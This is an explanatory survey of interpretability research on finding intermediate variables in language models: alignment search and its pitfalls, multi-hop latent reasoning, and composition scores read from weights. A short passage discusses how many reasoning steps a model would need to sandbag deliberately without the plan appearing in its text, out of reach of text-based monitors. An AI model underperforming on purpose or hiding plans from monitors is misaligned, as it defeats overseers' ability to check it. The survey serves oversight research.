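Rotating a layer can help researchers find intermediate variables. Researchers trained a network on a task called hierarchical equality, where the input is two pairs of items and the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, no sets of neurons in the trained network corresponded to those two intermediate results, but researchers found them by rotating one hidden layer.

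A perfect score does not show that the model has already computed the variable at that point. Suppose a different network keeps 3, 4 and 5 in three separate entries of its stream, and a later component adds them up. Swapping along the direction $(1,1,0)$ raises the first two entries by 2.5 each, to $(5.5,\,6.5,\,5)$, and the answer is again 17. By the definition, this network implements $S=a+b$ just as well as the first network does, although no component has yet added $a$ and $b$. Searching inside the subspace can distinguish the two networks. In the second network, swapping the first entry alone gives 19. No swap could reliably do that in the first network, because its stream no longer contains $a$ and $b$ separately.

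This difference appeared in the original DAS experiments, which found perfect alignments for both equality and lexical entailment, a relation between words such as "puppy" and "dog", where the first implies the second. The subspace for entailment could be split into parts that held the identities of the words, but the subspace for equality could not.

A swap also combines two runs, and may produce an activation that the model never produces by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes harmless departures from normal activations, in directions that don't affect the model's behaviour, from pernicious ones, which activate pathways that normal inputs don't. When the departure is pernicious, the model's answer after the swap is poor evidence about how it normally works.

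### When any algorithm fits any network

DAS as described uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible mapping of the activations, including nonlinear ones. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if all such mappings are allowed, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, under a few conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer, and for each possible answer, every layer must have some activation that leads to it. The network also needs enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

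Roughly, the result holds because every input produces a different activation, so a flexible enough mapping can identify the input from its activation. It can then look up what the algorithm would answer after the swap and produce an activation that makes the network give that answer. The mapping then solves the problem, and the network only produces the output. Sutter, Minder and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting, and the theorem doesn't show that anyone could learn such a mapping from limited data.

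They therefore tried to learn such maps. On hierarchical equality, they trained a three-layer network to over 99% accuracy and compared rotation-type linear maps with maps made from reversible neural networks. For the obvious algorithm, the score with non-linear maps was close to perfect in every layer, while the score with linear maps fell substantially in the third. The linear result alone might suggest that the intermediate results were no longer there. The most complex maps even reached over 80% on untrained networks with random weights. An algorithm that simply copies the first item stayed near 50% with every map type, so in practice the method could not fit every algorithm. Further experiments suggested that the maps were too small to fit this one.

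The second test used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task. But non-linear maps reached 100% IIA on randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every step, including before training. Linear maps scored almost perfectly only at the end of training, and their score roughly followed the model's accuracy.

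These random models did not solve the task, so the theorem does not cover them. They make the practical problem worse, since a high score from a flexible map is no evidence that the network does anything like the algorithm. The dilemma in the title is that a researcher who allows only linear maps may miss variables stored in other ways, while one who allows more flexible maps has no principled limit on how complex they can be. The older debate about how complex a probe may be ran into the same problem and never settled it.

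It is unclear how much linear maps miss. In August 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable that was represented non-linearly in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks had learned some non-linear representations. In 2026, Sutter, Yao and colleagues saw growing evidence that neural networks store relevant information non-linearly.

### Parasite features

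Keeping to linear maps doesn't remove the problem either. When DAS swaps a single coordinate, it changes the base activation by

$$h_{\text{new}}=h_{\text{base}}+\big(r\cdot(h_{\text{source}}-h_{\text{base}})\big)\,w.$$

The swap reads the difference between the two runs along a direction $r$ and writes it along a direction $w$. These directions are the same if the map is a rotation, but they can differ if it is a general linear map. The swap can then connect a direction that separates the inputs by some property to another that steers the output. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature if the two directions are unrelated in the model's own computation.

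Even a rotation can do this if it reads and writes along a diagonal. Suppose a model writes "are" if its number direction is positive and "is" if it is negative, and also has a gender direction that doesn't affect this choice. "The man" gives −1 for number and −3 for gender, and "the woman" gives −1 and +3. The gender values differ by 6. Swapping the value along the line halfway between the two directions from "the woman" into "the man" adds half of that difference to both the number and gender values for "the man". Its number value rises from −1 to 2, and the model writes "are". The experiment seems to show that the subject's gender controls whether the verb is plural.

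Sutter, Yao and colleagues proved that such a linear map exists whenever the inputs fall into two groups that are far enough apart along the first direction relative to the spread within each group. They also proved a similar theorem for rotations. Its conditions are stricter because a rotation can't amplify the difference it reads.

They then looked for parasite features in trained models, using a rotation followed by a linear map on two of the coordinates. In Pythia 1B, they trained the search on 400 sentence pairs to make the subject's gender control the verb's number, and the resulting swap had a strong effect on pairs not used in training. In Qwen2 1.5B, the best swap shifted the odds between the two verb forms by a factor of about 17, compared with about 8 for a plain rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the plain rotation and the more flexible map both shifted the odds by a factor of about 12.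 They leave open whether the plain rotation had also found parasite features.

No researcher would seriously propose that gender controls verb number, so this case is harmless. The other main case is a hypothesis that researchers do hold. When Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers, it might store a variable for whether the last digits produce a carry. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't, so copying the variable from the second problem into the first should give 81. Plain rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded, most clearly at layer 20.

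Two further results suggest that the method had found a subspace that can change the answer but that Llama doesn't normally use to carry. First, the same method could make the supposed carry variable change the answer by any number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy for each, whereas a real carry should only change it by 10. Second, when the researchers deleted the two-dimensional subspace, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random subspaces left it at about 99.1%. The second result is weaker evidence than it appears, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Neither result rules out that Llama represents the carry in some other, perhaps non-linear, way.

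### What can be done about it

Muratore and Mathis respond to the theorem about flexible maps by using only linear ones. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) works out which changes to a representation are safe once each concept has its own block of coordinates. Any reversible change inside a block preserves every abstraction built on the blocks, and so does moving coordinates around, as long as one keeps track of which block they belong to. Every other change breaks at least one abstraction. For example, suppose the first of two bits $(x_1,x_2)$ is replaced with a bit that records whether they differ. Setting $x_1$ to 0 now means copying the second bit into the new first bit, rather than setting one variable to a fixed value. This result helps researchers carry an intervention from one representation to another, but it assumes the blocks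 are correct, so it doesn't cover parasite features, which are incorrect blocks.

Another remedy is to require that an alignment work on new kinds of input. Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained their flexible maps on sentences with one set of names. The maps scored high on new sentences with those names but low on sentences with different names, as one would expect of a lookup table. An ordinary held-out test set, with familiar names, would not have revealed the problem.

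Parasite features pass this stricter test. In another experiment on Llama, Sutter, Yao and colleagues made the topic of a review, food or entertainment, control whether the model called its sentiment positive or negative. They trained on words such as "movie" and "meal", then tested on new adjectives and new topic words such as "concert" and "breakfast". On average, the swap still made the intended label 37 times more probable relative to the other. Testing on new words rules out memorised answers but not parasites, because a direction that separates food from entertainment also does so for new words. Detecting a parasite requires controls like those in the carry experiment: trying to align a variable that the model can't plausibly have, and deleting the subspace to see whether the model depends on it.

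Many scores fall between chance and 100%, which could mean that the variable is roughly right everywhere or exactly right for some inputs. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, separate these cases by testing whether swaps work in both directions between each pair of inputs, then searching for large groups in which nearly all pairs pass. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to compute "($p$ and $q$) or $r$", where $p$, $q$ and $r$ are simple comparisons between tokens. At one place in the model, the subspace that seemed to hold the final answer had an IIA of 0.78. The inputs split into two groups by whether "$p$ and $q$" was true, and swaps worked within each group but not between them. The subspace held $r$, which equals the final answer whenever "$p$ and $q$" is false. Repeating the procedure recovered the rest of the algorithm.

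One variable tested in Gemma 2 2B was the position of an item in a list of ten. Only 24% of input pairs passed the interchange intervention test overall, but the variable worked well for items near either end of the list. A classifier using sparse autoencoder features could predict which new inputs the variable would work for, and within that group the interchange intervention accuracy was 98%. A monitor could use such a classifier to tell when to trust a reading.

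A high IIA within a group can also be uninformative. A proposed variable in Llama for the language spoken in a city had an overall IIA of 14.3%, but about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. Swaps within these groups replace English with English or Spanish with Spanish, so the correct output stays the same, and almost any subspace that has no effect on the output would score well. Li and colleagues therefore count the proposed variable as a failure.

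All these tests need someone to propose the variable first. Muratore and Mathis reduce the work by having the researcher list the possible answers and say which one a swap should produce, instead of writing a whole algorithm. The results on a standard benchmark are about as good. But the researcher still has to know what to look for, which Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, note is impossible for systems that people don't fully understand, such as a network that predicts protein folding. They propose to learn the algorithm from the network's activations instead, on the assumption that many neurons share a few common causes and effects. So far they have tried this on simulated systems and on one network that does arithmetic.

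## Intermediate variables found in language models, and when they arrive

In several cases, researchers have guessed which intermediate variable a model uses and confirmed the guess by changing that variable. In the best-known example, the variable is the name of a US state.

### Texas, between Dallas and Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital, or it might have learned a direct link between Dallas and Austin during training. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the intermediate step.

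They trained a more readable substitute for the model's MLPs, with 30 million features across all layers, and traced which features influenced which on this prompt. They then grouped the important features by hand. Some represented Dallas, some Texas and some capitals in general, while others raised the probability of the output "Austin". In the trace, the Dallas features activated the Texas features, which combined with the capital features to produce "Austin".

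The substitute only approximates Claude, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the trace on Claude itself. They inhibited one group of features at a time by setting the features to a negative multiple of their normal strength. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. When they inhibited the features for naming a capital, the model's answers were no longer capitals.

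Next, the researchers changed the middle step. They ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features stood for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is close to an interchange intervention, except that the researchers chose how strongly to activate the new features. Swaps that brought in a place other than a US state needed stronger activation, possibly because such places fit less naturally into the computation that follows.

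In the Dallas case, the variable is a group of directions, and later layers can use a value taken from another sentence. Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut that operates alongside the two-step route, so the model doesn't depend on this variable alone. They say their method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they try and that they published the successes, so it is hard to tell from this case how common such steps are.

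### A sum stored on circles

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B calculates the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 into February. The model handles weekdays and hours of the day the same way. Language models represent the months as points around a circle, so a model could in principle move halfway around the circle instead.

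Distributed alignment search, applied at the last token of the question, located these steps. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the subspace for the starting month or for the number of months to add gave the predicted answer more than 95% of the time. Right after that MLP, the success rate for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, while swapping the subspace for the result gave the predicted answer 100% of the time. The best subspaces had 8 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions for months and weekdays, and 16 for hours and ordinary sums.

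These scores don't show whether the result at that point is already "February" or still 14. To find out, Feucht and colleagues copied the activations there from one kind of question into another. Copying them from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Copying them from "six months after August" into an addition problem produced "14", and never a month. The activations also distinguished 3 from 15, which both lead to March. Copying from months into addition gave the expected number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases. Copying from addition into months, weekdays and hours worked at least 40% of the time.

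Llama gets some months wrong, for example on "twenty months after October". In 63% of these cases, the swap still produced the correct sum (here 30). Llama had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to the right month, which nobody could have told from the answer alone.

To store a sum $n$, Llama uses positions on six circles at once:

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right),\qquad T\in\{2,5,10,20,50,100\}$$

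The number 14 lies four tenths of the way round the circle with period 10, in the same place as 4 and 24, and seven tenths of the way round the circle with period 20. The circle with period 2 only separates odd numbers from even ones. All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 share a position on every circle, which would explain why some swaps produced 114.

About 0.2% of the neurons in the layer's MLP, 28 in total, do most of this computation, in clusters that each handle one period. Setting them to zero cut the model's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero instead left accuracy at 86%. Deleting the supposed carry variable in the same model had little effect. A position on the period-10 circle gives the last digit, and a position on the period-100 circle gives the whole of any sum below 100, so this way of adding doesn't need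 a carry. That may explain why searches using plain rotations found no carry.

Changing the circles also changes the answer. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for the circles on ordinary addition, then used them to edit activations in the other tasks. In "four months after March" the sum is 7, so setting the circles to 6 should give June. These edits shifted the output towards the intended answer in every task. But the researchers had to make the circles ten times larger than normal, so later layers may also use other information. The study covers only one model, Llama, and doesn't explain how it gets from 14 to February.

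### The slope of a line

In *How Do Transformers "Do" Math?*, Kantamneni, Kim and colleagues looked for an intermediate variable in 25 tiny transformers with one to five layers. These models process numbers instead of text. Each input is a list of pairs $(x,y)$ with $y=wx$, followed by one more $x$, and the model must predict the matching $y$. The slope $w$ is the same throughout a list but never appears in it. An obvious method is to estimate $w$ from the pairs and multiply it by the final $x$.

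A network might store the slope $w$ in an altered form, so the researchers searched for combinations of $w$, $w^2$ and higher powers. The larger models mostly represented $w$ along a direction. Three models showed signs of storing $w^2$, and powers above two added nothing. Many of the smaller models had no clear trace of the slope.

To test whether the models used the slope $w$, Kantamneni and colleagues learned a map from $w$ and $w^2$ to the activations and used it to set the encoded slope to 0.5. They then divided each predicted $y$ by its $x$ to see which slope the model had applied. The edit succeeded in four models, partly succeeded in five and failed in 16. It worked in the models that were best at the task. One model that stored $w^2$ produced outputs that fitted slopes of both 0.5 and −0.5, which have the same square.

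In two of the four-layer models, the slope explained the same share of the variation in the activations, but the edit affected the two models very differently. The share of variation a variable explains is therefore a poor guide to how much the model depends on it.

### When the middle step comes too late

In Llama, the sum is ready only after layer 18, which leaves 13 of the model's 32 layers to convert it into a month. Layer 10 can't use a result computed at layer 30 in the same pass, which limits how many steps a model can take before it has to write out an intermediate result.

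Answering "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" requires knowing that John Lennon performed the song and that his spouse was Yoko Ono. Researchers call this a two-hop question and Lennon the bridge. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of 82,020 such questions and studied six open models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters. They read the models' activations with Patchscopes, a method that inserts an activation into another prompt and has the model describe it in words.

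The bridge typically appeared in early layers, at the word "Imagine", and the answer appeared in later layers, at the end of the question. On questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge first appeared at layer 8.9 on average and the answer at layer 13.5. A monitor that recorded every layer would usually have recorded the bridge before the answer appeared. Reading the bridge from that record is harder, since Patchscopes found it at "Imagine" in only 46% of these cases.

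Biran and colleagues then examined questions for which a model could recall both facts but failed to combine them. They suspected that the bridge appeared after the layers that could have used it. For example, if a model can look up Lennon's spouse only in layers 5 to 12, and the bridge (Lennon) appears at layer 14, the layers that could have supplied "Yoko Ono" have already run.

To test this, they recorded an activation at a later layer, then ran the same question again with that activation inserted at an earlier layer, a procedure they call back-patching. The activation then passed through the layers in between a second time. This corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token position. These figures are upper limits, because a question counted as corrected if back-patching worked for any pair of layers. The average arrival times are weaker evidence,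 because the bridge appeared later in failures than in successes in four of the six models, but slightly earlier in the other two.

Training experiments support the same conclusion. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o learned invented facts through extra training. They failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with one learned before the extra training. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models combine facts reliably if the second look-up resembles those in training, and otherwise fail, even when they have learned both facts. One explanation is that the later layers did not store the second fact because training had not required them to. The paper proposes a looped architecture, which runs the same layers more than once so that the facts stored in them can be used again.

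### Answers without the middle step

A correct answer doesn't prove that the model computed the bridge. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model may guess the United States because it has often seen the two names together. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore exclude questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. Biran and colleagues tested shortened questions. If "The spouse of Imagine is" was enough to produce "Yoko Ono", they dropped the full question.

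Longer chains raise further doubt about whether the bridge appears before the answer. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four hops. On four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer first appeared at layer 4.2 on average, at the end of the question, while the first bridge didn't appear until layer 5.6, at the subject's name. This reversal did not occur on two-hop questions.

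Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many associated facts at once, across several token positions, and that attention in later layers selects among them. In their account, an early trace of the answer works somewhat like an intuition and has more influence in weaker models and on longer chains. They also cite earlier work in which models still answered some questions correctly after researchers removed the knowledge needed for the first hop.

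Readings from such early layers are noisy, although the reversal remained after the researchers filtered out doubtful ones. A name that Patchscopes finds at layer 4 also may not be what produces the final answer. But if a model does get from Dallas to Austin by association, there is no intermediate step through Texas for a monitor to detect.

### How many steps fit into one pass

Models learn to answer questions that require two look-ups late in training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on people's birth years. Every model scored at least 99% on questions that required one look-up. When questions required two, most models scored near chance, and only models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens reached about 50%. Most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of background text accompanied the question.

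The largest commercial models do better. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested models on questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Greenblatt chose the questions so that shortcuts would rarely help, and the models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-hop questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions correctly, but every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. Greenblatt couldn't switch off Gemini's written reasoning and had to suppress it indirectly, so there is a small chance that its scores are too high.

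In another test, Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts into the prompt. When the question and tables were repeated, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and over 75% of four-hop ones. So four steps can fit into one pass when attention can fetch each fact from the text. This suggests that, without the tables, the model is limited by which stored facts are available at the right layer, as Biran and colleagues' explanation would predict.

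Gemini's best scores also relied on filler. Its three-hop score rose from 18% to 34% when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question. Filler adds positions at which the model can work in parallel, without adding layers.

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied those positions in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%. They read the activations with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer. The intermediate values appeared in the same order of depth as without filler, but were spread across the dots.

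When DeepSeek had to add the atomic numbers of two elements, one number appeared at the early dots and the other at later ones. Their sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. In failed attempts, both numbers were present but the sum was missing. On problems that add a given number to a single recalled fact, copying the cached keys and values at the dots from one question to another raised the first question's answer from 96th to 11th place among the candidates for the second, and made it the model's output 13% of the time. So the dots influence the answer but don't fully determine it.

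Brauer and colleagues automatically recovered the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of cases by having a language model choose among candidates from the logit lens. A reader of the output would have seen only dots. However, the tasks divide into clean steps with short answers, which makes the values easier to recognise.

A larger jump came in September 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 questions, with no written reasoning. One set of questions asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor was the one whose name is on the airport of a certain city, and each version added a step to finding the city:

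| How the question identifies the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from 20 or 50 attempts. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four to five hops and Sol's at two to three.

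*Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) discusses reports that Astra runs some of its layers repeatedly. This need not make it much deeper than a model that runs each layer once. Sheffield and colleagues note that 60 layers run twice can have about the same depth as 120 separate layers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that current frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth, according to *万字详解GPT-6 Astra* (2026) from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻.

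Subramani suspects that looping helps because it gives the model several chances to retrieve facts. In a model with 120 separate layers, a fact stored only in layer 20 is available once. If 60 layers run twice, it is available at step 20 and again at step 80, so the model can still use it when the bridge arrives at step 30. Biran and colleagues' back-patching did much the same by hand. OpenAI attributes the gain to the model being more intelligent, not to recurrence. Subramani objects that a more intelligent model would still need some mechanism for doing more look-ups in sequence. Outsiders can't settle this without details of the architecture.

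Another measure of the change is a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take on tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that the horizon without written reasoning had been growing about half as fast as the estimated horizon for software tasks with written reasoning. Most gains since GPT-4 had come from reasoning in text. The median forecast, using data up to April 2026, was that the horizon without written reasoning would be seven minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's at probably 15 to 40 minutes already. The range is wide because Astra came close to the maximum score on many of the tests.

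It is unclear how many hops a dangerous plan would take. Subramani guesses zero to three for simple sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, and many more for sandbagging that withstands serious attempts at detection. If that is right, even models before Astra could do enough hops in a single pass for the simple kind. The plan might then never appear in the text, so a monitor would have to look for it in the activations.

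## Channels between components, read from the weights

Researchers found the variables described so far by running a model on chosen questions and examining or changing its activations. The weights determine the directions along which each component reads and writes, so researchers can also work out, without running the model, which components can pass information to which others.

### Induction and the indirect-object circuit

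Researchers check such methods against two mechanisms that earlier experiments traced in running models. One is induction, which continues a sequence that occurred earlier in the text. If a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie" again, a model can predict "Curie" even if it never saw the name in training. Two attention heads in different layers usually do this together. At "Curie", a previous-token head attends to the preceding token, "Marie", and writes it into the stream along directions reserved for the previous token. At the second "Marie", an induction head attends to the position where "Marie" is stored as the previous token and copies "Curie" from there.

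Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested this account on two-layer models without MLPs, in a replication published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Forcing the early head to attend to exactly the previous token preserved 99% of what the head contributed to the model's predictions. A simple rule for the induction head preserved about 65% of its contribution, and extending the rule to longer matches preserved another 10%. Scherlis found that the early head copies the token into a new subspace, which is a communication channel in the narrow sense, and that the induction head's query-key matrix maps the copy back to the usual embedding.

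*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes a second route, which uses positions instead. At the second "Marie", a duplicate-token head attends to the first "Marie" and copies its position. The induction head then attends to the token right after that position.

The other mechanism completes sentences like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". In GPT-2 Small, duplicate-token heads detect that "John" occurs twice, inhibition heads use this result to turn attention away from "John", and mover heads copy the name that still receives attention. About two dozen heads take part. Researchers call such a group of components that work together a circuit.

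### The composition score

Let $W$ be the matrix through which one component writes to the stream and $R$ the matrix through which a later component reads from it. The composition score is

$$C=\frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F}.$$

The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1, and scaling either matrix doesn't change it.

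If both components are attention heads, $W$ is the earlier head's output-value matrix. The score then comes in three versions, depending on which input of the later head the message enters:

| Version | Matrix product $RW$ | What the message changes |
|---|---|---|
| Key | $W_{QK}^{\text{later}}\,W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}}$ | Which positions the later head finds |
| Query | $(W_{QK}^{\text{later}})^\top\,W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}}$ | What the later head searches for |
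| Value | $W_{OV}^{\text{later}}\,W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}}$ | What the later head copies |

In the usual induction circuit, the previous-token head's output feeds into the induction head's keys. An inhibition head's output feeds into a mover head's queries, and a duplicate-token head's output feeds into an inhibition head's values.

The key score uses the later head's full query-key matrix, not just its key matrix, because a key that no query matches has no effect on attention. A message can also enter both the keys and the queries. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) proves that the normalised score for this combined effect cannot exceed either the key score or the query score, so the combined effect doesn't need a separate entry.

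The score is simplest for two neurons. The writer then has a single output direction $w$ and the reader a single input direction $r$, and the formula reduces to

$$C=\frac{|r\cdot w|}{\|r\|\,\|w\|}=|\cos\theta|,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them. The score is 1 if the directions coincide, 0.5 if they are 60 degrees apart and 0 if they are at right angles.

A head uses many directions at once. A standard technique, the singular value decomposition, splits any matrix into components that each read along one direction and write along another, with a strength called the singular value. Wang shows that the squared score is a weighted average over all pairs of directions:

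$$C^2=\sum_{k,\ell}p_k\,q_\ell\cos^2\theta_{k\ell}$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the reader's total squared strength in its $k$-th input direction, $q_\ell$ is the share of the writer's total squared strength in its $\ell$-th output direction, and $\theta_{k\ell}$ is the angle between those two directions.

The formula also gives the level to expect by chance. The squared cosines between a direction and $d$ perpendicular axes add up to 1, so a random direction has an average squared cosine of $1/d$ with any given axis. If we rotate the writer at random, the mean of $C^2$ is therefore exactly $1/d$, whatever the strengths. GPT-2 Small has $d=768$, so the root mean square of $C$ is about 0.036.

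Two heads can't score close to 1 unless each puts nearly all its strength into one direction. If two heads of GPT-2 Small used the same 64 directions with equal strength, they would score 0.125. Two neurons whose directions are 60 degrees apart would score 0.5.

### Channels of one or two dimensions

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, calculated the score for heads in GPT-2 Small already known to interact in the indirect-object circuit. These heads did not reliably score higher with their partners than random heads did. The researchers called the results largely noisy and uninterpretable, and split each head into its 64 components to score them separately.

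One component of inhibition head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6, both counted from zero) now stood out. Its score with mover head 9.9 is five standard deviations above the average for head 8.6's components. Each of the other inhibition heads also has one dominant component, and duplicate-token head 3.0 reaches the inhibition heads mainly through two components. Information therefore passes between these heads through channels of one or two dimensions, in a stream of 768 dimensions.

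To test whether the model uses the channels, Merullo and colleagues deleted single components from the weights and measured how much more the mover head attended to the right name ("Mary") than to the first mention of the repeated one. Deleting the best-matching component of one inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7 to 14%, but had little effect for head 7.3. When they kept only the best-matching component of each inhibition head, the difference fell from 0.7 to 0.3. When they instead kept only the component along which each head writes most strongly, it fell to 0.04, so the strongest components are not necessarily the ones that carry the message.

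Merullo and colleagues then replaced an inhibition head's output with points along its one-dimensional channel. Depending on the direction they moved along the channel, the mover head's attention shifted away from either the first or the second name in the sentence, whatever the names were. The channel carries a single number that represents a position in the text, so a monitor that searched it for "John" or "Mary" would find neither name.

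Merullo and colleagues also swapped the signals between pairs of nearly identical prompts. The swap removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the right name, but made the model choose the other name in only 35% of cases. A direction that earlier researchers had optimised to change the answer scored 111.5% and 45.1% on the same two measures. Because Merullo and colleagues took their directions from the weights instead of searching for whatever changes the answer, those directions are less likely to be the parasite features described earlier.

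The inhibition channel also helps explain a weakness of GPT-2. In Merullo and colleagues' laundry-list task, the prompt lists several objects to buy, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to name the missing one. They wrote 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20. GPT-2 does worse as the list grows, and it tends to name the last object whether or not that is correct.

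With more than two objects, changing one component could shift the mover head's attention only to the first or last object. Merullo and colleagues therefore varied three inhibition components together and recorded which object the mover head attended to for each combination of values. The three-dimensional space of combinations divided into wedges, one for each position in the list. The wedges shrank as the list grew and began to break up at around nine or ten objects.

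Setting the three components to a point in the right region raised accuracy on three-object lists from 64% to 86%. On eight-object lists, it raised accuracy to about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four objects. Choosing the region requires knowing the correct answer, so this isn't a practical repair. The result suggests that the channel can hold more positions than the model manages to use, but that its capacity is limited. Larger models also get worse with longer lists, but more slowly. Merullo and colleagues don't know whether those models use the same mechanism.

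The method failed for key composition. No single component stood out between previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5, so the researchers focused on the query and value channels.

### A map of every pair

Wang kept the heads whole and applied the score, under the name "coupling coefficient", to every pair of components in which one can write to the stream before the other reads it. The components include heads, individual neurons, and the embedding and unembedding matrices. GPT-2 Small has 633 million such pairs, and Pythia-6.9B, the largest of the seven models, has 134 billion. Rearranging the products so that most matrices are only as wide as a head makes it feasible to score them all. This takes 15 seconds for GPT-2 Small and 11 minutes for Pythia-6.9B on one consumer graphics card.

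Wang then standardised the score of each pair of heads:

$$z=\frac{C^2-1/d}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}[C^2]}}$$

The variance is what random rotations of that pair would produce, and Wang gives an exact formula for it. A $z$ of 2 means that the pair's squared score is two standard deviations above chance.

Standardising matters because narrow channels barely change the raw score. If two heads of GPT-2 Small each use 64 directions with equal strength, share exactly one of them, and are otherwise oriented at random, the shared direction is a perfect one-dimensional channel, yet it raises the typical score only from 0.036 to 0.039. Because the score averages over $64\times64=4{,}096$ pairs of directions, random rotations hardly change it, so 0.039 is nearly eight standard deviations above chance. For heads that concentrate their strength in a few directions, the score varies more by chance, and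 the same raw score would be weaker evidence of a channel.

Averaged over the three versions, between 70% and 89% of each model's head pairs were at least two standard deviations from chance. Many of them scored below it:

| Version | GPT-2 Small: above / below chance | Pythia-6.9B: above / below chance |
|---|---|---|
| Key | 55% / 34% | 84% / 4% |
| Query | 61% / 27% | 50% / 10% |
| Value | 25% / 65% | 31% / 50% |

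A score below chance means that the later head reads from directions that the earlier head writes to less than it would if the two were randomly oriented. In a randomly initialised model, only 2 to 3% of pairs fall outside the two-standard-deviation range on either side, so training produces both coupling and avoidance. In Pythia-160M, most key and query pairs were already above chance after 1,000 training steps, and none were below. Avoidance developed mainly later, with the share of value pairs below chance rising from 7% at step 1,000 to 63% at the end of training. Wang does not explain why value composition has more avoidance than coupling.

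The figures for the Pythia models need some caution. These models encode position by rotating queries and keys by an amount that depends on the distance between tokens. This rotation comes between the query and key matrices, so Merullo and colleagues considered the key and query scores impossible to calculate cleanly for such models. Wang's formula ignores the rotation and multiplies the matrices directly.

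### Whether the whole-head score is too noisy

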